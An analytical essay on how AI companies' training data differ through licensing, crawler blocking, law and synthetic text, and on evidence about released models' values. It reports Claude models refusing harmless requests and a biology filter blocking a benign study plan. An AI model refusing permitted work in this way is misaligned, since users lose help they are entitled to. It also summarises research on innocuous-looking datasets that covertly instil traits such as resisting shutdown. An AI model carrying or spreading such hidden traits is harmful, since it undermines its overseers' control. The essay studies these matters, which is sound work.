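Two companies with the same documents can still have an unshared portion of training data if they use those documents in different proportions. Suppose company A trains on 80% web pages, 15% code and 5% books, and company B on 60%, 30% and 10% (all invented figures). The overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each category, 60% + 15% + 5%, or 80%. The other 20% is the unshared portion, d in the earlier calculation about historical models.

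Filtering can also make the labs' web pages differ. The Olmo 3 developers kept fewer than 4% of the documents they started with. Many of the rest were duplicates and spam that any developer would drop, but another company's quality classifier could choose quite different pages from the same crawl. The Olmo 3 developers also removed pages that weren't in English, while a company that wants customers in India or Japan has good reason to keep them, including articles from the national media there.

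### Text that rivals lack

A company's own platforms are the most obvious source of exclusive text. Elon Musk's xAI trains its Grok models on public posts from X, his social network. Since June 2025, X's terms have forbidden outside developers from using posts to train similar models. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Google trains on some YouTube videos.

Google also has an advantage because it runs a search engine. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, is suing it over the AI summaries in its search results. According to Press Gazette, Penske complains that it can't keep its articles out of those summaries and still appear normally in search. A publisher gives up much less by turning away a smaller AI company.

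Court records show that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Rivals could buy and scan the same books, and Meta had used one of the same pirate libraries, so the two companies' book collections probably overlap a good deal.

### Paying to train and paying to quote

Companies also buy text from publishers, but many of these contracts leave the corpus unchanged. A training licence lets a developer use articles to adjust the model's internal numbers. A display or retrieval licence lets a chatbot look up an article when a user asks a question, place it in the prompt and quote or summarise it. The industry calls this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. The article can change that answer but not the model, so such a contract has no corpus effect in the sense defined earlier.

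One publisher can sell both training and retrieval rights. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Financial Times's 2024 agreement with OpenAI covers summaries with links and training on articles, including paywalled ones. The dataset *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists the newspaper's agreement with Microsoft as retrieval only. Labs can also pay separately for training. OpenAI pays Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild and Politico, a one-off sum just for training, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*.

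The legal scholar Matthew Sag warns that outsiders easily misread these contracts. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), he argues that several of the best-known ones are more about reliable access and retrieval than about permission to train. Reddit, for instance, doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so it mainly sells a dependable feed of them.

Retrieval has become a larger part of the licensing market. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive, had tracked 99 publicly reported deals by September 2026. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he reports that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the share of deals that permit some training may have fallen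 by less than the difference between these figures.

Kelly's earlier count of 91 deals, in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), shows a growing share involving live access or attribution. These made up two of 12 deals in 2023 and 11 of 28 in 2024, and he projected 34 of 36 for 2026. Kelly does not think training is finished, and if nearly all new deals involve live access or attribution while a good many still emphasise training, a fair number must do both.

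Payment methods support the same conclusion. Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing* explains that usage fees have replaced lump sums. A fee for each use is easy to calculate for retrieval but not for training, because nobody can reliably trace a model's answer to the articles it was trained on. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to join a collective licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their work. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which a publisher may earn less when an AI product checks a fact against its article than when the product displays its detailed election results with credit.

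### Who had licensed what by late 2026

*Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), from the public-relations site Everything-PR, lists more than 40 deals up to 26 November 2026, mostly from news reports. The table gives examples from that list and the other sources on licensing. Contracts are private, so some deals in the right-hand column may also allow training.

| Company | Reported to allow training | Reported for use in answers |
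|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Axel Springer (2023), Financial Times (2024) | Axios, The Guardian, The Washington Post (2025), Folha de S.Paulo (2026) |
| Google | Reddit (2024) | Associated Press (2025), Reach (2026) |
| Meta | News Corp (2026) | Reuters (2024), CNN, Fox News, USA Today (2025) |
| Amazon | The New York Times (2025) | Condé Nast, Hearst (2025) |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins (2024) | Financial Times (2024), People Inc. (2025), Nine (2026) |
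| Anthropic | None announced | Associated Press (2026) |

OpenAI has the most announced deals, 24 of the 91 in Kelly's June count. Its largest, with News Corp, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years and covers the Wall Street Journal, The Sun and many Australian papers. Under the deal, as announced in 2024, OpenAI can display the articles in answers and use them "to enhance its products", which could include training. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed Groupe Figaro and the French media division of the luxury company LVMH.

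The buyers also choose publishers differently. An industry source quoted in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* said that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more, and Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. If those contracts permit training, a company that signs one publisher per country will get text that reflects that publisher's outlook more than a company that buys from many.

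Google's agreement with CNN, announced on 15 October 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell what a company has bought. CNN's press release, published in Editor and Publisher as *CNN announces AI partnership with Google*, describes "enhanced content rights" for experimental features in Google products. A CNN executive adds that the network will be paid for the "delivery and use" of its intellectual property in connection with AI products. Neither phrase mentions training or rules it out. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Google says it pays its news partners for extended display rights and for ways of delivering content.

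Some journalists nevertheless described the CNN agreement as a training deal. Keys (2026), in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*, wrote that Google would use the content to train AI programs and features. The summary line of Katz (2026), in *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*, makes the same claim, although the article itself refers to expanded content rights. They may be right, because The Information had reported in June, from an unnamed source, that Google was asking publishers in the programme for broad rights that could include training. Publishers that refused would eventually lose an annual fee, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*. More than 400 publications had joined by October, so if the contracts include this right, it would cover far more than CNN's content.

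From what has been reported, Anthropic's agreement with the Associated Press is narrower. Adweek revealed it on 4 November 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, writes that Claude answered election-night questions with up-to-the-minute polling data credited to the agency. Everything-PR calls the data election results, but Ehsan notes that Adweek's report mentions neither results nor the agency's archive. As reported, the deal supplied data for Claude to display that evening and no training data, though neither party has publicly explained what the contract permits.

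The Associated Press had earlier licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and a live feed to Google for Gemini in January 2025. A chart that marked all three companies only as AP customers would make their access look far more alike than it is.

### A licence is seldom exclusive

Reddit has sold access to both Google and OpenAI, and Axel Springer has sold access to OpenAI and Microsoft. Media and the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking* lists other sellers with more than one buyer. These contracts can make two companies' corpora more like each other and less like a third company's.

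Even that third company may already have the text. The New York Times licenses its articles to Amazon and is suing OpenAI for using them without permission. If the allegation is true, both companies trained on the newspaper, though only Amazon paid for it. Reddit similarly accuses Anthropic of accessing its site more than 100,000 times after being asked not to, which Anthropic disputes. Licences are therefore a poor guide to which companies have a text, though they are a better guide for paywalled archives and future articles.

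The quantities are also small. Sag estimates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on. That is about 47 million tokens a year, so a century of the newspaper would be about 0.03% of the corpus if none of it were repeated.

Unannounced deals could add much more. Kelly quotes a former Meta dealmaker who thinks there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean thousands. This is an insider's guess, but it's a reason not to treat the table as complete. Another executive told Kelly that Anthropic had probably paid for content privately before its first reported news deal.

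### Who blocks the crawlers

Publishers can also refuse AI companies permission to collect their pages. A website's robots.txt file sets out where crawlers (the programs that collect pages) may go, but a crawler can ignore it. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, began refusing all crawlers by default on its consumer news sites, with more than 60 exceptions. It said it wanted to make AI companies negotiate.

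The number of websites blocking crawlers grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined the websites behind C4, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of C4's tokens and 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sites. Most of these restrictions were about a year old.

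The blocking has been politically uneven, at least among large American outlets. When the company Originality AI checked 44 leading news sites in January 2024, nearly all, including the New York Times and the Guardian, blocked AI crawlers. None of the right-wing outlets in the sample, which included Fox News, Breitbart and the Daily Caller, did so. The sample was small and is now almost three years old. Fox News and the Daily Caller have since sold content to Meta, which gives them a reason to start blocking other AI companies' crawlers.

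In 2025, Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. If crawlers obey these files, recently collected web text will contain a smaller share of professional journalism than the web itself. Blocking by independent publishers has similarly raised the share of state-controlled outlets in English web data.

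Most of this blocking changes every company's corpus in the same direction, because a newspaper that blocks all AI crawlers drops out of everyone's new data. Differences arise when the newspaper then licenses its articles to one company, or when some crawlers ignore the block. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that around 300 publishers asked the US Congress in September 2026 to ban crawlers that disguise themselves. Older text is mostly unaffected, because anyone can still download the copies that Common Crawl made before the blocking began.

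### What the law keeps out

American courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted text without permission is fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on this doctrine, and the Justice Department has supported OpenAI's position in one case. Until the courts decide, more cautious companies may exclude text that others keep.

European law allows companies to copy text they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice. Opt-outs do little about text collected earlier. DPCMO, which represents Danish publishers, argues in its case against OpenAI that its members had no way to opt out until the exception entered Danish law in the summer of 2023, and that OpenAI trained on their articles until at least the summer of 2024. A company that collected pages before their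 owner opted out could hold text that a newer competitor should not collect.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. Under the official template, a large developer must list the biggest public datasets it used and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. It must also say whether it trained on users' data and name any publicly available models that generated synthetic text for it.

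These summaries can show that two companies scraped the same domains, but not how much weight either gave them. Under the template, developers report the total amount of text only in broad bands, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. They must state whether they have commercial licences and for which media, such as text or video, but need not name the publishers they pay. Two summaries could therefore be almost identical even if one model had trained on ten times as much of a particular newspaper as the other.

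Chinese rules restrict content more directly. A 2024 technical standard for public AI services says developers should sample each source before collecting it and reject the whole source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, which includes text that undermines state power or the socialist system. A small share of banned political writing on a site could therefore keep its recipes and football reports out of the training data too. The standard also tells developers who use foreign text to combine it with domestic text in reasonable proportions.

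If Chinese developers follow the standard, their corpora will lack Chinese dissident writing that American corpora contain. It is hard for outsiders to know how strictly they follow it. The caution of Chinese assistants is weak evidence, since some of it probably comes from post-training.

### Text written by models

Language models now write a growing part of what other models learn from. If two developers use the same model to write or rewrite text, their corpora become more alike. If each uses its own, they may become less alike. Suppose that a share s of each corpus is synthetic and that the developers differ in a share u of the rest. The unshared portion of the whole is then

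same synthetic text: d = (1 − s) × u

entirely different synthetic text: d = (1 − s) × u + s

If s is 0.2 and u is 0.05 (again invented), d is 0.04 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Who writes the synthetic text would then matter much more than any difference in web pages. But 0.24 is an upper limit, because text can be unshared without being very different. Two models that learned from the same web will often write similar explanations of photosynthesis or even of immigration policy.

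Developers of open models, including those of Olmo 3 and talkie, often train on other models' output. The leading American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their chatbots' answers, which limits how openly these companies can borrow from each other. Their models still train on one another's writing, because people post many chatbot answers on the web and rarely say which model wrote them.

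Shared synthetic text may pass on traits of the model that wrote it, even if the text never mentions them. This is called subliminal learning. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used this and other methods to search for harmless-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour. In one method, they told a model to adopt a trait, had it answer ordinary questions, removed every answer that hinted at the trait and fine-tuned another model on the rest. Across all their methods, they collected 6,575 datasets with side effects on eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown.

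Machine-learning researchers shown a sample of 64 datasets identified the resulting behaviour only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A leading language model identified it 86% of the time. Many of the datasets also produced their effects in models of other sizes and families than the small one used in the search. A developer who borrows a rival's text could therefore import a tendency that people would miss when reading it.

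However, Ye and colleagues deliberately looked for such datasets, and they tested fine-tuning on about 150 examples at a time, not pretraining on billions of mixed documents. The subliminal methods also worked better for simple preferences than for complex behaviour. In Cloud and colleagues' original experiments on subliminal learning, traits did not pass between models built on different base models, so most rivals' models would not pick up traits from one another this way.

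Synthetic text that a company produces for its own use, such as Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution, is more likely to make models diverge. A company can also have its model rewrite millions of ordinary web pages in a clearer style. Its rivals may start from the same pages, but each company's version will reflect what its own model kept, softened or left out.

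## Could licensing deals alone shift a model's values?

A publisher's archive is a tiny part of a training corpus of trillions of tokens, so licensed text would have to be very large in volume or unusually influential to change a model's values. No one appears to have tested this directly by training matched models with and without licensed text and comparing their values. A rough estimate is still possible from the size of such archives and the politics of open corpora.

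### How much text a licence adds

Suppose that a company licenses ten million news articles averaging 800 words, at 1.3 tokens a word:

10,000,000 × 800 × 1.3 = 10.4 billion tokens

That is 0.07% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size of Llama 3's. If the developer shows the model every article five times and removes other text to make room, the share is 0.35%. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest well-documented models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. At 36 trillion, the repeated archive would be 0.14%.

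Ten million articles is a generous assumption. At the rate Sag assumes for the New York Times, the newspaper would need more than 200 years to produce that many. Its chief executive puts its output much higher, at about half a million works of journalism a year, according to PPC Land's *New York Times journalism costs 2bn a year* (2026). At that rate it would need 20 years, though the count may include photographs and videos. Either way, an archive that large is closer to a bundle from several publishers than to a typical single deal.

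### From tokens to politics

In Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, Ceron and colleagues classified 3.84% of the sampled documents as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77. Suppose that 30% of the licensed articles lean right and 5% lean left. That is a strong slant. Among the expert-rated news articles that Ceron and colleagues used to check their classifiers, 14% leaned right and 26% leaned left. If the archive makes up 0.35% of the documents, the new shares are

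left-leaning: 0.9965 × 3.84% + 0.0035 × 5% = 3.844%

right-leaning: 0.9965 × 2.17% + 0.0035 × 30% = 2.267%

The ratio falls from 1.77 to 1.70, still within the range of existing open corpora (1.66 to 2.55). Without the repetition, it would be 1.75, within the margin of error of the original estimate (1.73 to 1.82). Bringing the ratio down to one would take about 18 archives of this size and slant, each repeated five times.

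If a base model expresses right-leaning views as often as they appear among the political documents in its corpus, the archive would raise that rate from 36.1% to 37.1%. If a rival bought an equally slanted left-leaning archive, its model's rate would be 35.7%. The two models would differ by only 1.4 percentage points.

Post-training could magnify a gap between models, but probably not one this small. Under the earlier formula for ideal reinforcement learning, the ratio between two models' odds never changes. The archive raises the odds of a right-leaning answer by about 4%, so training that followed the formula couldn't produce a gap of more than 1.1 percentage points between models trained with and without the archive.

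The calculation also treats the archive's share of tokens as its share of documents, which could be misleading in two ways. First, Ceron and colleagues left code, mathematics and non-English text out of their samples. Only about half of Llama 3's corpus was general knowledge, so the archive would be 0.69% of the comparable text. Second, the other documents may not be the same length as the articles. If they were twice as long, the archive would make up 1.4% of the documents, and if they were half as long, its share would fall below 0.69%. The table shows how the ratio changes under these assumptions.

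| Use of the archive | Share of documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.77 |
| Pretraining, each article once | 0.07% | 1.75 |
| Pretraining, each article five times | 0.35% | 1.70 |
| The same, counting only general text | 0.69% | 1.63 |
| The same, if other documents are twice as long | 1.4% | 1.51 |
| Midtraining, each article once | 10.4% | 0.68 |

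Adjusting for general text and document length pushes the ratio just outside the range of existing corpora, but the change is still much smaller than the difference between the Pile and Olmo 3's corpus. This may not hold for midtraining.

### When a small share could matter

Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. The same ten million articles, shown once each, would make up about a tenth of a mix that size. The political balance would reverse, from 1.66 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one to about 1.5 right-leaning documents per left-leaning one. The model would also see these articles late in training, when text probably has more influence on it.

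In Olmo, by contrast, documents from the large American news sites that lean left or right made up 1.29% of the pretraining corpus but only 0.12% of the midtraining mix. Developers who choose midtraining text to improve mathematics and code have little reason to add political news. A company that has paid for well-edited prose might still add it for its quality, and would then be adding its slant too.

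An archive can also dominate a subject on which there is little other text. Suppose a corpus contains 20,000 documents about a disputed dam in rural Australia, and a licensed local newspaper adds 5,000 articles, each included five times. The newspaper supplies 56% of the text on the dam. If 70% of its articles favour the dam, compared with 40% of the other documents, the overall share in favour rises by about 17 percentage points (the figures are invented). The same newspaper would have little effect on immigration or abortion, which people discuss widely online.

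Whole languages can be in the same position. Ten million articles contain 8 billion words, which is a small amount in English but a large one in Norwegian. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) assembled a mainly Norwegian corpus of 40 billion words from the web, open government reports and out-of-copyright works. It also included some English, other Scandinavian languages and code. If an archive of 8 billion words were added, it would make up about a sixth of the total. OpenAI has a partnership with the Norwegian newspaper group Schibsted, one of many deals listed in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). If such a deal includes training, it could affect answers in Norwegian far more than a similar American deal would affect answers in English.

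A slanted archive might also change how a model portrays people on one side. Large right-leaning American news sites supply 0.20% of Olmo 3's pretraining documents, so adding an archive from one of them that made up 0.35% of the documents would nearly triple their share. The model might then portray conservatives more like newspaper columnists and less like bloggers, even if it adopted a conservative persona no more often than before.

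Controlled experiments also show that small amounts of text can change a model's answers. Adding machine-written documents that made up about 1% of the training data changed how models handled dilemmas about AI, and 6,400 scripted articles made Llama 2's answers more favourable to China's government. The licensed archive in the example has over 1,500 times as many articles, so quantity alone is no obstacle. But most licensed news would lack the advantages these texts had. The machine-written documents closely matched the test, and the scripted articles came last in training, in a model trained on very little Chinese until then.

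### Why the real effect is probably smaller

Much licensed text isn't new to the developer, because crawlers had already collected it or other websites quote it. If half of the archive is already in the corpus and the developer adds only the missing half, the new text makes up 0.17% of the corpus instead of 0.35%. Giving the whole archive extra weight would still change the mix, but the developer could have done that with the scraped copies.

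Rival AI companies can also license text from the same publishers, since most of the more than 70 deals covered in Outsell's *AI Licensing* are non-exclusive. When two companies train on the same newspaper, both models' values can shift without diverging.

Many licences would add no news to the corpus. Media and the Machine counted 91 deals in June 2026, of which only 48 were for news. The others included music, images and video. Some newer agreements are for services instead. The Media Copilot reports that Yelp's deal with OpenAI, for example, includes a button for requesting a quote from a local business.

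In experiments by Feng and colleagues, partisan news had only a modest effect on RoBERTa, even though it wasn't mixed with other text and came at the end of training. A licensed archive mixed into trillions of other tokens should have less effect on widely discussed subjects, though larger models may respond differently.

### Models with and without publishers' text

The closest study to a direct test comes from Norway, where the government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. De la Rosa and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on a 40-billion-word corpus and another on an extended corpus of 82 billion words, including 27 billion from books and newspapers controlled by publishers. They trained a second pair on the same two corpora, starting from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained on other text. All four models received the same amount of training and then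 the same fine-tuning on nearly 5,000 instructions.

The publishers' text raised the total score on language tasks by 6.7% in the models trained from scratch, but by only 0.6% in those that started from Mistral. A new archive may add less to a model already trained on a lot of text. Leading commercial models were trained on far more text than Mistral, though the effect on values may not follow the same pattern as the effect on language skills.

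The only test related to values combined questions about social bias with questions about common misconceptions. The extended corpus lowered the scores of models trained from scratch by 2.5 points out of 100 before fine-tuning and 4.5 afterwards. It raised the scores of models that started from Mistral by 3.4 points before fine-tuning and 4.1 afterwards. Fine-tuning did not close either gap, but the two gaps were in opposite directions, and each model was trained only once. The extended corpus also contained more foreign-language web text, so publishers' text was not the only difference between the corpora.

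This experiment can't settle whether licences change a model's values, because publishers supplied a third of the extended corpus, nearly 100 times the share in the example above, and the researchers did not ask the models about politics or contested moral questions. Others cannot run those tests because the researchers agreed not to release the models trained on the protected text.

Models trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text offer a different comparison, because their corpora leave out most modern journalism. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus drawn from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates and old books. The corpus includes news only from sites that publish under open licences, and it excludes text written by language models. Two 7-billion-parameter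 Comma models trained on it performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models trained with similar amounts of computation, so commercial news was evidently not essential to reach that level.

Langlais and colleagues describe Common Corpus, a multilingual corpus of about two trillion tokens. It has little in common with ordinary web corpora, and its overlap with the 1,000 biggest websites in FineWeb was less than 2% of pages. The researchers trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, which did about as well as others of their size on tests of grammar, everyday reasoning and choosing the right ending for a story.

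Those tests don't measure the models' values, and no one appears to have published a values comparison for either family. Such a comparison would be informative because the corpora are unusual. A model that learned about politics from parliamentary debates and court decisions might well have different defaults from one that learned from blogs and newspapers. It would still be hard to attribute a difference to missing journalism, because the corpora also differ from typical ones in other ways. Common Corpus, for instance, contains many books and periodicals from before 1900, and its developers made a value judgment when they filtered these for language that is offensive by modern standards.

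### Licensed text in answers

Articles licensed only for retrieval can still slant a chatbot's answers, because an article's choice of facts and quotations can carry over into the chatbot's summary. A user who sees only the answer can't tell this slant from the model's own leanings. Asking the same question with search turned off would help separate the two.

Different chatbots already rely on different news sources. In *Revealed* (2026), the progressive British think tank IPPR tested four AI tools on 100 news queries and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the BBC in none, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5%. The Guardian has a contract with OpenAI, and the BBC has tried to block AI companies. But the Guardian was also the most common source for Google's Gemini, at 53%, so the OpenAI contract may not explain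 the Guardian's prominence on ChatGPT.

A much larger study has the same problem. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cites pages from publishers with OpenAI deals 48% more often than pages from publishers without one. The companies attribute this to the deals, but publishers with OpenAI deals had a 46% advantage across all the AI search tools they studied. The advantage more likely arises because OpenAI signs large, well-known publishers, which every search tool tends to cite.

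Models can also differ in the political lean of the sources they choose without any licensing deal. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models, all now old, for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet linked to somewhat more right-leaning outlets, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to somewhat more left-leaning ones. Anthropic had no announced news deal at the time, so a licence probably doesn't explain Claude's choices. GPT-4o mini's sources tilted right even though models usually give left-leaning answers on political questionnaires, which suggests that a chatbot's sources are a poor guide to its dispositions.

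### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would pretrain four versions of a model and then give them identical post-training. The first would use an ordinary corpus. The second would have licensed articles spread throughout pretraining, and the third would have the same articles only in midtraining. The fourth would replace the licensed articles with an equal amount of news on the same subjects from outlets with a different slant, to separate the effect of the slant from the effect of training on more news.

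The models needn't be large. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens in all, and at that scale about 370,000 articles, each repeated five times, would match the 0.35% share in the example. Training each version three times, from different random starting points, would show how much models differ by chance. At roughly $40,000 a model, the 12 runs would cost about $480,000.

The researchers should measure values before and after post-training, with search turned off and questions chosen in advance. Some questions should cover widely debated subjects, and others should cover subjects on which the archive supplies much of the training text. Three runs of each version could reveal a 17-point shift on a local dispute, but a one-point shift in general political leaning would be almost impossible to detect. If scores for models trained on the same text had a standard deviation of two points (an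 invented figure), detecting the one-point shift reliably would take more than 60 runs of each version.

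## Do the labs' released models differ in values?

Until someone runs that experiment, the available evidence comes from comparing models that companies have released. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, but they can show whether the models' values differ and roughly by how much.

### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) made the largest such comparison in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in conversations with Claude, and had language models write a request for each pair in which the two values conflict. In one request, for example, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The language models also rewrote each request so that the user strongly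 favoured one value or the other. About 300,000 of the resulting requests were distinct enough to be worth comparing.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The researchers scored the answers against sample replies, the method that others later applied to Olmo 3. Each answer received a score for each of the two values, from 0 (extremely opposed) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (extremely favourable). The disagreement over a request is

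D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the twelve scores for the first value, and SD₂ is the same for the second. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high if D was at least 1.5. Six models scoring 1 and six scoring 4 would just reach that level. If eleven models gave the same score, the twelfth would have to be at the opposite end of the scale.

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the first figure could be this high even if any two models rarely disagreed. If each pair disagreed on only 2% of requests, independently of the others, at least one pair would disagree on 1 − 0.98⁶⁶, or about 74%, of them, which is almost exactly the observed share. Real disagreements overlap, since one unusual answer makes a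 model disagree with several others, so the true rate per pair is probably higher than 2%. The second figure is better evidence of a real division. Neither figure applies to ordinary conversation, because the researchers designed the requests to produce conflict.

To compare companies, Zhang and colleagues took 43,960 requests on which models disagreed strongly, had Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each model's answer apart, and sorted these into 26 categories. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than the others. OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini favoured emotional depth. Grok's preferences are less clear, because they group it with OpenAI's models on efficiency in one passage and with Gemini on emotional depth in another. For some categories, such as business effectiveness and social equity, models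 didn't divide clearly by company, although some models expressed these values up to 4.5 times as often as others.

Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most frequent outliers. Grok 4 often went along with requests that other models resisted, while the Claude models sometimes declined requests that others treated as harmless. When a grieving user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of a late father, three Claude models offered sympathy but would not write it.

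### How much is a tendency to refuse?

Many of these differences may reflect how readily each model refuses requests, which also complicated the results for Olmo 3. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also re-examined the twelve released models, giving each value a refusal score, which is the share of its most favourable sample replies (those marked 6) that refuse the request. The Claude models' rankings of values had strong positive correlations with these scores, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had strong negative ones.

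The second version of the test uses requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse. Rankings on it still correlated with the refusal scores, because a model that favours one protective value tends to favour the others. General caution is a real disposition that evidently differs between companies' models. But this difference is much simpler than each company's models having their own set of priorities, and post-training targets caution directly.

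Some refusals come from filters outside the model. Anthropic ran Claude 4 Opus with a filter for dangerous biology, which also blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on biological topics to this filter.

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026) reports that rankings built from the 43,960 requests sometimes predicted behaviour in other situations unrelated to safety, but not consistently. Tang, Pan and colleagues found in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* that a model's ranking of values is not stable when the prompt style changes.

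### Moral judgements

Asking models to judge other people's conduct largely avoids refusals, because there is no request to turn down. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short scenes and asked them to rate how wrong the behaviour in each was, from 0 to 4. The scenes come from an earlier survey of American adults and draw on psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which traces moral intuitions to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

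On average, the models judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another. OpenAI's models, except the old GPT-3.5, differed from all the others, mostly because they judged disloyalty so leniently. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly.

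The way Kirgis calculated the scores might explain part of that gap. Kirgis used the probabilities of the possible answers for most of the OpenAI models, but averaged ten answers for Claude and Gemini. However, the Grok models were scored the same way as OpenAI's and still ended up closer to the American average than OpenAI's did.

Within almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from that average. Kirgis concludes that differences between models also grow with capability, but the evidence is mainly about their distance from people. The models also moved in a common direction, towards more concern for care, fairness and liberty and less for loyalty and authority, which can take them further from public opinion without taking them further from one another.

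### Preferences that converge

Other research suggests that models become more alike as they improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. From the choices they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how much the model wants it. They assumed that

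P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Two outcomes with equal averages each win half the time.

The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be, even if they came from different families. Most models also had similar preferences among 150 proposals for US policy. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is pretraining on overlapping text, but they did not test this.

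Some of the convergence may simply reflect more consistent answers. Random variation hides similarities, as a standard formula shows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a model's scores that isn't noise. Suppose the true correlation between any two models is 0.8. Two weak models with reliabilities of 0.4 would appear to correlate at 0.32, and two strong ones with reliabilities of 0.9 at 0.72, although the underlying preferences were equally similar in both pairs. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models chose more consistently. Similar post-training could also bring preferences together.

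### Similar answers to open questions

Models from different companies also write similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the cosine similarity between the lists. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while different models' answers to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they mention pretraining data, post-training and text copied from other models as possibilities.

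In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study's baseline, which used answers to unrelated requests, was too weak. Such answers share no subject, so any two sensible answers to the same request will seem similar by comparison. They built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level they treat as the original study's threshold for convergence. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with settings meant to increase variety, about two to three times the share in the stricter baseline, so a smaller effect remained.

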